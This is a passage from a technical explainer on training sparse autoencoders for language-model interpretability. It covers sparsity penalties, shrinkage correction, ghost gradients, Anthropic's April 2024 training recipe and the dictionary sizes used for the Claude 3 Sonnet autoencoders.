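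Despite a better frontier, the features were harder to interpret, and the team traced this to their density. The tanh autoencoders had many more high-density features than the L1 ones, and the densest were active on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that is active that often is unlikely to stand for anything as specific as Arabic script. The team varied $A$ and $B$ over a wide range and tried several small changes to the architecture, but could not get rid of these features. (It returned to the question of dense features in June 2024.)

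One theory was that L1 works partly *because* it penalizes strong activations. Under L1, a feature that is active on one token in ten incurs the full penalty on all of those tokens, which adds up to a large push toward lower activations. Under tanh, most of that push disappears once the activations are large. In the simplest version of the theory, only the total push matters, so a strong enough tanh penalty would eliminate the dense features. The team increased the penalty and the dense features remained, so it rejected that version, but it had no other good explanation.

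Some later evidence suggests that penalizing strong activations can be useful. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares autoencoders trained from different random seeds by how many of their 50 most important features they share. With an L1 penalty, they shared 95–100% in every model. Gated autoencoders on GPT-2, whose sparsity penalty does not act on the strength of active features, shared only 11%. Adding a penalty on those strengths raised this to 98%. Reconstruction improved slightly, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. These experiments test reproducibility rather than density, so they do not explain why the tanh penalty failed, but they make it less plausible that shrinkage is purely harmful.

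Anthropic's team put the tanh penalty aside but still thought a different sparsity penalty might well be part of a solution to shrinkage. It used tanh again in its January 2025 recipe, together with learned thresholds. Another candidate is p-annealing, which penalizes $f^p$ with $p$ below 1 and lowers $p$ toward zero during training. The slope of this penalty, $p f^{p-1}$, also falls as the activation grows. Reducing shrinkage does not necessarily keep features alive, however. In *Aligned Training* (2026), p-annealing by itself left about 27% of the features dead on one layer of Pythia-160m.

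### Correcting the activations after training

Wright and Sharkey proposed keeping the L1 penalty during training and then correcting the shrinkage it causes. Statisticians already do this with the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. The Lasso selects a few variables and shrinks their coefficients. Statisticians can then re-estimate those coefficients by running a second regression on the selected variables without the penalty.

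For an autoencoder, the repair has three steps:

1. Train a standard autoencoder with the L1 penalty.
2. Freeze the encoder and insert a scaling factor for each feature between the encoder and the decoder.
3. Train the scaling factors, and optionally the decoder, on reconstruction error alone.

The encoder decides which features are active, so freezing it leaves L0, the number of active features, unchanged. When Wright and Sharkey also trained the encoder, or even just its bias, L0 rose drastically because the loss no longer included a sparsity penalty.

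Wright and Sharkey found that training the scaling factors alone reduced the squared error by 6%. It also closed 16% of the gap in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, between the original language model and the model running on reconstructions. Training the decoder as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. The extra training needed only 20–30 million tokens to converge. Training the original autoencoder for the same number of extra tokens, with its penalty still on, changed almost nothing.

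Their measurements only partly match the single-feature formula. As it predicts, weak features needed the largest scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of a feature's strength and its scaling factor. But the formula also predicts that a feature's frequency should not matter, and features that were active more often needed larger scaling factors (the corresponding correlation was 0.79). Something besides the subtraction of $\lambda/2$ must affect the scaling factors, perhaps interference between features, which the formula leaves out.

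The method also can't repair whatever the L1 penalty has done to the encoder. To test how much this matters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard autoencoder trained on a one-layer model and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's activations. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap between the standard autoencoder and their gated one, so most of the gated design's advantage must have come from better feature directions. This is consistent with the 91% in the 2026 test, which chose new activations separately for every input, whereas a feature's scale and offset are the same for all inputs.

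### Ghost gradients

The January 2024 update addressed the other side effect, dead features. Resampling acts only at a few fixed points in training, whereas ghost gradients give these features a training signal at every step. Anthropic described the procedure as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction as usual, and the residual $\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ that it fails to capture.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead features, using an exponential in place of the ReLU. A feature counts as dead after 2 million tokens without activating, compared with about 100 million in the October recipe.
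3. Scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this scaled output and the residual.
5. Rescale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error, and add it to the loss.

If $p_i$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$, the combined output and its error, before the rescaling in step 5, are

$$\mathbf{g}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{dead}} e^{p_i}\,\mathbf{d}_i \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ghost}}=\left\lVert \mathbf{r}-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert}{2\lVert\mathbf{g}\rVert}\,\mathbf{g}\right\rVert_2^2$$

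Training treats both scale factors as constants, so no gradient passes through them.

Unlike a ReLU, an exponential is positive everywhere and always slopes upward, so dead features get a gradient. A feature with a pre-activation of −3 contributes $e^{-3}\approx0.05$ of its direction, and raising the pre-activation raises the contribution. The factor of one half makes the output too short, so lengthening it tends to reduce the error, and that requires higher pre-activations. The gradient also turns the decoder columns of the dead features toward what the live features fail to reconstruct.

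Ghost gradients tend to push a dead feature's pre-activation up, but they don't do so on every input. Differentiating the loss for a single dead feature shows that the pre-activation rises only on inputs where the feature's direction is within 60 degrees of the residual. On other inputs the pre-activation falls, though the direction still turns toward the residual.

In Anthropic's tests of ghost gradients, few features stayed dead, and often none did. The autoencoders performed at least as well as ones trained with resampling that had the same number of live features. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed to train an autoencoder, but the team thought this was often worthwhile. The share of dead features grows with dictionary size, and in very large autoencoders more than half could be dead even with resampling. A smaller autoencoder with no dead features may then take less compute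 to train than a larger one with many.

A month later Anthropic reported a bug that had marked all features as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss had applied to every feature. When the team fixed it, the ordinary training loss got worse. The team also reported that ghost gradients had helped a lot in one-layer models but had made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. It said it did not have a good understanding of when or why they helped.

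*Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2024) gives a likely explanation for the bug, found by Senthooran Rajamanoharan. Step 3 fixes the length of the combined output, however many dead features produce it. If a thousand similar features are dead, each supplies about a thousandth of the output and gets a small update, whereas a single dead feature supplies all of it and its update can be orders of magnitude larger. But the push needed to revive a feature should not depend on how many others are dead. Treating all features as dead at the start would have spread the signal across the whole dictionary, making each update smaller.

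A simple correction is to multiply the ghost loss by the fraction of features that are dead. The original version had typically done worse than resampling in Google DeepMind's tests. The corrected version was about as good as resampling, on models from one layer up to Pythia-2.8B, and deliberately reproducing the bug no longer helped. This is fairly strong evidence for the explanation, because a single change had both effects.

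Training still diverged occasionally when a supposedly dead feature activated strongly, because a pre-activation of 10 becomes about 22,000 after the exponential. Capping the exponential at 1 stopped the divergence. Even so, the team saw no compelling reason to switch from resampling.

### The tips withdrawn in March 2024

In March, Anthropic withdrew several of its recent recommendations, including those on ghost gradients, the Adam optimizer's beta1 setting, and pruning. Other changes to its training, some of them bug fixes, had lowered its losses, and with those in place the team no longer saw meaningful improvements from the earlier recommendations.

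Beta1 controls how much past gradients influence each Adam step. At 0.99 the step reflects roughly the last hundred gradients, and at 0 it reflects only the current one. With beta1 at 0, a feature that is inactive throughout a batch gets no update to its encoder weights, whereas with a high beta1 old gradients keep changing them. The February tip was to set beta1 to 0. Google DeepMind's team found that this usually helped and never hurt. They also found that removing the October recipe's shared bias made results slightly worse with beta1 at 0.99 but made little difference with beta1 at 0.

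After training, pruning removes features that seem useless. One way to identify them is to cap the length of decoder columns at 1 during training instead of fixing it there. The L1 penalty pushes the columns of useful features up to the cap, but not those of useless features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes autoencoders for GPT-2 trained this way. Its criteria for pruning were a column length below 0.99, a maximum activation below 1 and a density below one in a million. Google DeepMind's team also tried capping column length. With a little weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero, the lengths separated into two groups that roughly matched other measures of usefulness. But reconstruction and sparsity neither improved nor worsened.

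The withdrawn tips were not necessarily mistakes, because Anthropic had tested each one on the training setup it had at the time. How much a change helps depends on what is wrong with the setup. Reviving dead features helps a lot when half the dictionary is dead. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe left fewer than 1% of features dead, so it used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, and it set beta1 to 0.9. When someone combines published tips, two changes that each help on their own may fix the same problem, in which case the second adds work but no further benefit.

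Other groups kept using some of the tips after March. *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's large public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, used a beta1 of 0. So did *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), which combined it with the corrected ghost gradients. Their setups differed from Anthropic's, so the tips may well have helped there. For TopK autoencoders, Gao and colleagues added a loss closely related to ghost gradients, which trains dead features to reconstruct the residual. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test bed of artificial activation vectors, uses a version of this loss that shrinks when few features are dead, much like Google DeepMind's correction.

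## The April 2024 recipe and its new sparsity penalty

In April 2024 Anthropic published the training changes that had made its earlier tips unnecessary. The new recipe uses no resampling, ghost gradients or constraint on the decoder. Other researchers still measure new designs against it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), for example, lists it as the source of the standard autoencoders in SAEBench, a common test suite.

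### Decoder columns of any length

The team thought its most important change was to the sparsity penalty. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$ is the length of decoder column $i$. The October recipe fixed every column at length 1. Here the columns can have any length, and the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column.

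If decoder columns can have any length, an autoencoder can lower the plain L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a column of length 1, so it adds a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its column by 10 reduces the activation to 0.2 and increases the column's length to 10, so the feature still adds the same vector. L0 doesn't change either, but the L1 penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $0.2\lambda$, and repeating the rescaling can make it arbitrarily small. The new penalty stays at $2\lambda$, because it is $2\times1\times\lambda$ before the change and $0.2\times10\times\lambda$ after it. In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty, because it depends only on what a feature contributes to the reconstruction and not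 on how the scale is split between the encoder and decoder.

It is less obvious why the new penalty should work better than fixing the columns at length 1, which also stops the autoencoder from lowering its penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening columns to compensate. Any autoencoder with free columns can be rescaled to have unit columns without changing its reconstructions or its penalty. The lowest possible loss is therefore the same in both cases, so any advantage must come from how training proceeds.

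Leaving column lengths free could help for two reasons. The columns need no rescaling after each step, which avoids the October recipe's conflict with the Adam optimizer. Short columns can also change direction faster. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient is, so one step turns a column of length 0.1 about ten times as far as a column of length 1. Training can therefore search quickly for a useful direction when a feature starts with a short column.

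The best outside evidence comes from the JumpReLU paper, where Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B with both penalties. Reconstruction at a given sparsity was similar. But the autoencoders trained with the plain L1 penalty needed resampling and still had around 40% dead features at one layer, while those trained with the length-weighted penalty needed no resampling. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because the team also changed how an auxiliary part of the loss trains the decoder.

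Letting column lengths vary doesn't seem to help when the penalty doesn't depend on the strength of activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that doing so in JumpReLU autoencoders did not change the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. For TopK autoencoders, which have no sparsity penalty, Gao and colleagues got slightly better reconstruction by keeping the columns at length 1.

### The default settings

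The two Anthropic recipes compare as follows:

| | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | Length 1 | Any length |
| Encoder input | $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d$ | $\mathbf{x}$ |
| Initial decoder bias | Geometric median of the data | Zero |
| Initial encoder | Random | Transpose of the decoder |
| Scale of the data | Unchanged | Typical length $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 |
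| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Learning-rate decay | None | Over the last 20% of steps |
| Dead features | Resampled | Left alone |

The April defaults also include a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, gradient clipping, and a $\lambda$ that rises from 0 to 5 over the first 5% of training. Many of these settings now appear in public software. The tutorial *training saes*, for the open-source library SAELens, uses the same learning rate, the transposed encoder and the length-weighted penalty.

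### Scaling the data

Before training, Anthropic's team multiplies the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length of an activation vector is $\sqrt{n}$. Without this step, the effect of $\lambda$ would depend on the scale of the activations, which varies between language models. If the vectors were $c$ times as long, $\lambda$ would have to be $c$ times as large to keep the same balance between reconstruction error and sparsity.

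Fixing the average length at any number would solve this problem for models of the same width, but the choice of $\sqrt{n}$ matters when widths differ. A vector of length $\sqrt{n}$ has entries of typical size 1, and its overlap with a random direction is also about 1, whatever $n$ is. In the single-feature example from the discussion of shrinkage, a feature stays off if its strength is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=5$, that threshold is 2.5, which is about two and a half times the overlap expected by chance at any width.

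Other groups scale their vectors differently, so their coefficients need converting. *SAEBench* (2025) and the JumpReLU paper both set the average squared length to 1, which makes their vectors shorter than Anthropic's by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Anthropic's $\lambda=5$ therefore corresponds to $5/\sqrt{n}$ on their scale, or about 0.10 for Gemma-2-2B, where $n=2{,}304$.

Values of $\lambda$ from October 2023 are not comparable either. The October loss averaged the squared error over the entries of the vector, so its $\lambda$ of 0.004 is equivalent to about 2 in the April loss. The October recipe also left the data at its original scale, so $\lambda$ needs a second conversion. Scaling the vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{512}\approx22.6$ would turn the 2 into about 9 if their original average length was 5, or about 0.9 if it was 50.

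Anthropic has described the scaling in two ways. The April post sets the average length to $\sqrt{n}$, while Templeton and colleagues, in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper a month later, set the average *squared* length to $n$. The two agree if all vectors are equally long and nearly agree if the lengths vary only a little, but they can differ a lot if a few vectors are much longer than the rest. Suppose one vector in a thousand has length 100 and the rest have length 1. The average length is 1.1, but the square root of the average squared length is 3.3. Ordinary vectors would then be a third as long under the Sonnet wording as under the April wording, and a $\lambda$ of 5 would affect them as a $\lambda$ of 15 would under the April wording.

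This matters in practice because some vectors are much longer than the rest. Gao and colleagues scale each vector separately to length 1, and they believe one of the main effects is to give less weight to the first tokens of a passage. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe repeats the April wording.

### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

At the start of training, the decoder columns point in random directions and each encoder row is a copy of the matching column. The team does not tie the two sets of weights, so they can diverge from the first step.

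Copying the decoder directions into the encoder makes every feature useful immediately. When the reconstruction is still close to zero, adding a small amount $a$ of direction $\mathbf{d}$ changes the squared error by about $-2a\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x})$. With a copied encoder row and no bias, the feature is active only when $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is positive, so activating it lowers the error. If the encoder row were an unrelated random vector, the feature would raise the error about half the time it was active, and training would push it toward switching off before its encoder and decoder vectors had aligned.

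The transposed start has the strongest outside support of any item in the recipe. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI arrived at the idea independently. They trained autoencoders with 2 million features on GPT-2 and found that up to 90% of the features were dead without countermeasures. The transposed start and their auxiliary loss for dead features together accounted for most of the reduction in dead features. In a separate test with about 131,000 features, the transposed start also reduced the reconstruction error substantially. *SAEBench* likewise reports that it was important for avoiding dead features.

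The initial length of the columns has a weaker basis. Anthropic's team used values between 0.05 and 1, chosen "in an unprincipled way" from $n$ and $m$, and suggested 0.1 for most cases. A short calculation shows why both numbers matter. Let $r$ be the initial length of every column and $\mathbf{u}_i$ the direction of column $i$. Since the encoder row is a copy, feature $i$ adds $r^2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_i$ to the reconstruction. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$ over random directions is $\mathbf{x}/2n$, so the $m$ features together give

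$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \frac{m r^2}{2n}\,\mathbf{x}$$

With $n=512$, $m=131{,}072$ and $r=0.1$, the first reconstruction is about $1.28\,\mathbf{x}$, which is a good starting point. With 10 million features and the same $n$ and $r$, the reconstruction is nearly 100 times too long.

The team warned in its post that the initial reconstruction loss grows with $m$ and might cause trouble in very large dictionaries. By the formula, the best initial length is $\sqrt{2n/m}$, which is 1 for an expansion factor of 2 and 0.05 for an expansion factor of 800. That is close to the range the team had found by trial and error. The initial length may not matter much at moderate sizes, however. Gao and colleagues adjusted their encoder so that the first reconstructions had the right length, and in their tests this made no difference or slightly hurt the results.

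Both biases start at zero, and the encoder no longer subtracts the decoder bias from its input. In February, Anthropic attributed the nearly identical encoder directions of the features in the ultralow-density cluster to the offset from this subtraction. It attributed the cluster itself to the L1 penalty, which remains. Dropping the subtraction probably does little harm, since subtracting the bias either had no effect or helped slightly in the JumpReLU paper's tests, depending on the model and layer.

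### Warming up the penalty

With zero biases and random directions, about half of all features are active on every input when training begins. In the example with $n=512$ and 131,072 features, about 65,000 features are active, and their weighted activations add up to about 520. At $\lambda=5$ the penalty would be about 2,600, whereas an all-zero reconstruction would have a squared error of only about 512. Gradient descent would therefore begin by switching features off, regardless of whether they were becoming useful.

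Anthropic had described this danger in February as the L1 penalty killing features before they learn a useful direction. The April recipe avoids this by starting $\lambda$ at 0 and increasing it linearly over the first 5% of steps, or 10,000 steps in a default run. The features can first learn to reconstruct the data, and the penalty then gradually reduces how many are active.

Gao and colleagues used the same warm-up instead of resampling for the standard autoencoders they trained on GPT-4 as baselines. These generally had few dead features. The length of the warm-up varies between recipes. *SAEBench* uses 5,000 steps, about 2% of its runs. *SynthSAEBench* uses the first third of training for its L1 autoencoders, and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe uses the entire run.

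### The optimizer and the length of training

The recipe uses conventional Adam settings, with a beta1 of 0.9, a beta2 of 0.999 and no weight decay. Gao and colleagues found no major benefit from tuning the two betas.

The learning rate stays at $5\times10^{-5}$ for the first 80% of training and then falls linearly to zero. Smaller steps let the weights settle into a good solution instead of jumping around it. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried reducing the learning rate during training and saw no gain. Gao and colleagues tried several schedules and found no consistent reduction in the number of tokens needed, although they noticed informally that the number of dead features tended to fall as the learning rate did.

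A run of 200,000 steps with batches of 4,096 uses about 820 million activation vectors, a tenth of the October total. The team treated the number of steps and the learning rate as defaults and adjusted both using its scaling-law study from the same update. It believed its batches were below the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches no longer proportionally reduce the number of steps needed. Gao and colleagues used far larger batches of 131,072 to spread the work over many processors. When they trained until the loss stopped improving, batch size made little difference to the final loss.

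Gradient clipping limits the damage from an unusual batch. If the gradient over all the weights has a length greater than 1, the team scales it down to length 1. The post suggests that a better initialization might make clipping unnecessary. Gao and colleagues needed clipping for their GPT-4 autoencoders, which were unstable at higher learning rates without it, but not for their GPT-2 autoencoders.

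### Results for 131,072 features

Anthropic's team published nine runs on small models, each with 131,072 features, 200,000 steps and batches of 4,096. "Total activation" is the sum of the feature activations on each token, averaged over tokens, in the units of the scaled data.

| Activation vectors | $\lambda$ | L0 | Total activation | Normalized error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
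| One-layer model, MLP | 2 | 99.6 | 17.2 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| | 5 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| | 10 | 20.1 | 7.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 2 | 264.0 | 95.0 | 0.068 | 96.8% |
| | 5 | 69.9 | 56.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| | 10 | 26.5 | 39.4 | 0.185 | 88.4% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| | 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| | 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

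In the residual-stream runs, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 removes about 48 active features per token and lowers the loss recovered by 5.3 percentage points, or 0.11 points per feature. Raising it from 5 to 10 removes another 25 and lowers the loss recovered by 6.6 points, or 0.27 per feature, so each feature matters more when fewer are active. Between $\lambda = 2$ and $\lambda = 10$, L0 falls by a factor of nine but the total activation falls by a factor of only 2.4, so the activations that disappear must be mostly weak ones.

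The table also shows that the same $\lambda$ can give different L0 values even after scaling. At $\lambda=5$, L0 is 33 for the residual stream of the four-layer model and 70 for one of its MLP layers. Scaling removes differences in the size of the activation vectors but not in how many concepts a typical vector contains, so reaching a particular L0 still requires trying several values of $\lambda$.

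Even without resampling, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, on a test of 10 million samples. The October recipe often produced many dead or nearly identical features in large dictionaries. According to the April post, the new recipe worked "without issues" up to several million features, and adding features consistently lowered the loss. This assessment was too optimistic for a large language model. In the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, 35% of features were dead in a dictionary of 4 million and 65% in one of 34 million.

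### Rescaling the trained weights

Raw activations are hard to interpret because the decoder columns can have any length. An activation of 0.2 might be strong for a feature whose column has length 10 and negligible for one whose column has length 0.1. The meaningful quantity is the product $f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2$, which the penalty also uses.

After training, the team therefore converts the autoencoder into an equivalent one with columns of length 1. Let $\mathbf{w}_i$ be the encoder row of feature $i$ and $b_i$ its encoder bias. The new values are

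$$\mathbf{w}_i' = \lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\,\mathbf{w}_i \qquad b_i' = \lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\,b_i \qquad \mathbf{d}_i' = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2}$$

The decoder bias stays the same. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the activation grows by the same factor as the column shrinks, and every reconstruction is unchanged. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.2 and a column of length 10 becomes one with an activation of 2 and a column of length 1.

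A similar step can undo the scaling of the data. *SAEBench* folds its scaling constant into the weights after training, so users can feed in activation vectors at their original size. For a ReLU autoencoder, dividing both biases by the constant is enough.

### Choosing changes by their effect on the loss

Anthropic's team judged changes to the recipe by their effect on the training loss across a range of $\lambda$ values, dictionary sizes and language models. It was generally interested in changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the recipe while leaving the loss about the same. The team had not tested every part of the recipe separately, and it expected that some parts could be removed.

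L0 was a less suitable yardstick because the team had seen it drop by 30% while the loss barely changed. This can happen because features that barely activate count in full toward L0 but contribute almost nothing to the loss. Suppose 30 features are active at strength 1 and another 13 at strength 0.01, so L0 is 43 and the activations add up to 30.13. If the 13 weak features switch off, L0 drops by 30% but the sum drops by only 0.4%.

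The loss can't be used to choose $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ changes the definition of the loss, so the losses of two runs with different coefficients are not comparable. The team used its judgment to pick the coefficients that gave the most useful features in later analysis. It also said that the work aimed at a lower loss and "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". Two months earlier, the team had found with the tanh penalty that better metrics can accompany worse features.

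The new penalty also does not reduce shrinkage. It still increases with the strength of a feature, so in the single-feature example the value of $f\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert_2$ that minimizes the loss remains $\lambda/2$ below the correct one. The recipe includes no correction after training, although the post mentions Wright and Sharkey's method as a plausible addition.

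## Choosing the dictionary size: the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders

The April recipe has defaults for most settings, but the right number of features and training steps depends on the compute available. On a small model, a team can try many combinations. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized production model of March 2024, each large run took a lot of compute, so the team used runs that needed less to predict the best combination.

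### Features times steps

An autoencoder with $m$ features has about $2nm$ weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. Training on one activation vector takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight: two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute the gradients. With $B$ vectors in a batch and $T$ steps, the total compute is

$$C \approx 12\,n\,m\,B\,T$$

The language model determines $n$, and the team kept $B$ fixed, so compute grows with $m \times T$. With a given amount of compute, the team could train many features briefly or fewer features for longer. They used each activation vector only once, so a shorter run also means less data.

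Anthropic has not published $n$ for Sonnet, so take an invented length of 5,000. Training a million features for 200,000 steps on batches of 4,096 then needs about $4.9\times10^{19}$ operations. Doubling the features and halving the steps costs the same. Suppose four runs with this budget ended with these losses, also invented:

| Features | Steps | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 400,000 | 2,140 |
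| 1 million | 200,000 | 2,060 |
| 2 million | 100,000 | 2,030 |
| 4 million | 50,000 | 2,110 |

The best choice is 2 million features and 100,000 steps. The smallest dictionary has too few features to cover the data, and the largest has too little training. Repeating the search at several budgets gives the best pair of feature count and step count for each, and a line fitted through these pairs predicts the best pair for a budget too large to search.

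Anthropic first did this on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer. The trends looked similar when the team changed the weight of the L1 penalty or used L0 instead. But the team warned that the link between the loss and the usefulness of the features is imperfect and might break down at a large enough scale.

Templeton and colleagues found that on Sonnet, the lowest loss for each compute budget fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by roughly the same percentage. The best numbers of features and training steps also followed approximate power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. If features grew as $C^{0.6}$ and steps as $C^{0.4}$ (again invented exponents), ten times the compute would allow about 4 times the features and 2.5 times the steps. The team cautioned that the trend might change at larger budgets.

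All these runs used the same learning rate. The team then searched for the best learning rate at several of the best combinations and found that it also fell approximately as a power law as compute grew. They extended this trend to choose a narrow range of rates to try in the large runs, and kept whichever gave the lowest loss.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

The team trained its three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. It also sums the outputs of all earlier layers, which brings together the pieces of any concept the model spreads over several of them. The team chose the middle of the model because they expected it to contain the most interesting abstract concepts.

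With $\lambda=5$, each autoencoder had fewer than 300 active features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. They differed greatly in how many features were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Its 22 million dead features took up nearly two-thirds of every matrix multiplication, since a dead feature takes as much computation as a live one. In Anthropic's small-model runs with 131,072 features, fewer than 1% were dead by the same test.

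Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, but they did not explain why there were so many. OpenAI soon trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and a far smaller share of them were dead, so a high death rate isn't inevitable at this size. Some of the dead features may just be rare, since a feature active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 10 million tokens.

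The dictionaries were also very wide relative to the model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an outside critique, estimates that $n$ is at most 30,000 for Sonnet. If so, the expansion factor was at least 33 for the smallest dictionary and more than 1,100 for the largest, compared with 8 for the most closely studied dictionary of October 2023.

### How rare a concept a dictionary can reach

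To test how much of a subject the features cover, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a phrase naming a concept and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specifically about the concept. Even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of London boroughs, although Sonnet can list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them.

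Whether a concept has a feature depends strongly on how often it occurs. The team counted mentions of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in data similar to the autoencoder's training text, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts from each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept was 50% likely to have its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. This threshold was around one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a feature nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

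By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. If only 35% of features were live, as in the largest run, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. With the invented length of 5,000, that is about 29 trillion weights.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) uses a simple model to connect this rule with the power law for the loss. Suppose each concept is either absent or present at strength 1, and all concepts have perpendicular directions. Each time a concept occurs, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no feature, but only $\lambda$, which is below 1 in this model, if it has one. The loss is then lowest when the $m$ features cover the $m$ most frequent concepts. If the $i$-th most frequent concept occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$,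 the loss that more features could still remove falls in proportion to $m^{-\alpha}$.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give an example in which a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for New York state could together identify New York City. Their frequency counts are also rough, because a search for the element lead finds the verb as well.

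Under this rule, if an autoencoder must be trained on a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Compute then grows with the square of that number, so ten times the features need a hundred times the compute. In the combinations with the lowest loss, however, the number of features grew faster than the number of training steps. With the invented exponents, each tenfold increase in compute leaves 37% fewer training examples per feature. The average loss hardly reflects the harm to rare concepts, because they occur on so few tokens. The shortage of examples may be one reason so many features in the largest run were dead, but the team did not test this.

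Nobody knows how many features a complete dictionary of Sonnet would need. Readers discussing the outside critique guessed anywhere from 8.5 million to 500 million, depending on their assumptions about the model's size and how much it has memorized. Templeton and colleagues thought their own dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small to be complete. They estimated that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet itself.

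### Adding data on a chosen topic

A team that cares about one subject can add more text about it to the autoencoder's training data. In September 2024, Anthropic reported trying this on Sonnet. The team wanted features specific to biological weapons but found few in the dictionary of 34 million. The most relevant ones responded to a broader category, materials for making dangerous or illegal things such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text on the topic to the training mix, the most important feature for recognizing harmful prompts was specific to modifying pathogens.

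The frequency rule gives a rough estimate of how much extra text such a method needs. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens must appear about 80 times as often to reach one in 12 million.

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the autoencoders' training text or Sonnet's own determined what the features covered, because the two were so similar. The September trial helps here because only the autoencoder's data changed, so the choice of that data must matter. A reader of the outside critique described a more extreme case, in which an autoencoder trained only on chess data learned only chess features.

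Anthropic's short note covers a single topic and does not report how many new features appeared or whether others disappeared. The method also works only for subjects that researchers think of in advance, but autoencoders are attractive partly because they can reveal concepts nobody was looking for.

### Why lower loss can mean worse features

Larger dictionaries contain features for new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart among the nearby features in the smallest. But some of the extra features only subdivide existing ones. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

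It is less clear how many of the smaller dictionary's features still appear in some form in the larger ones. The outside critique checked 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the smallest dictionary and found related features in the largest for only 7. This is weak evidence of a loss, because Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive. One reader estimated an 80% chance that a full search would find related features for at least some of the other 15.

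Splitting can be harmless if a person can recognize the parts. A problem that is harder to notice is that a general feature can stay in the dictionary but stop activating on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this problem "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

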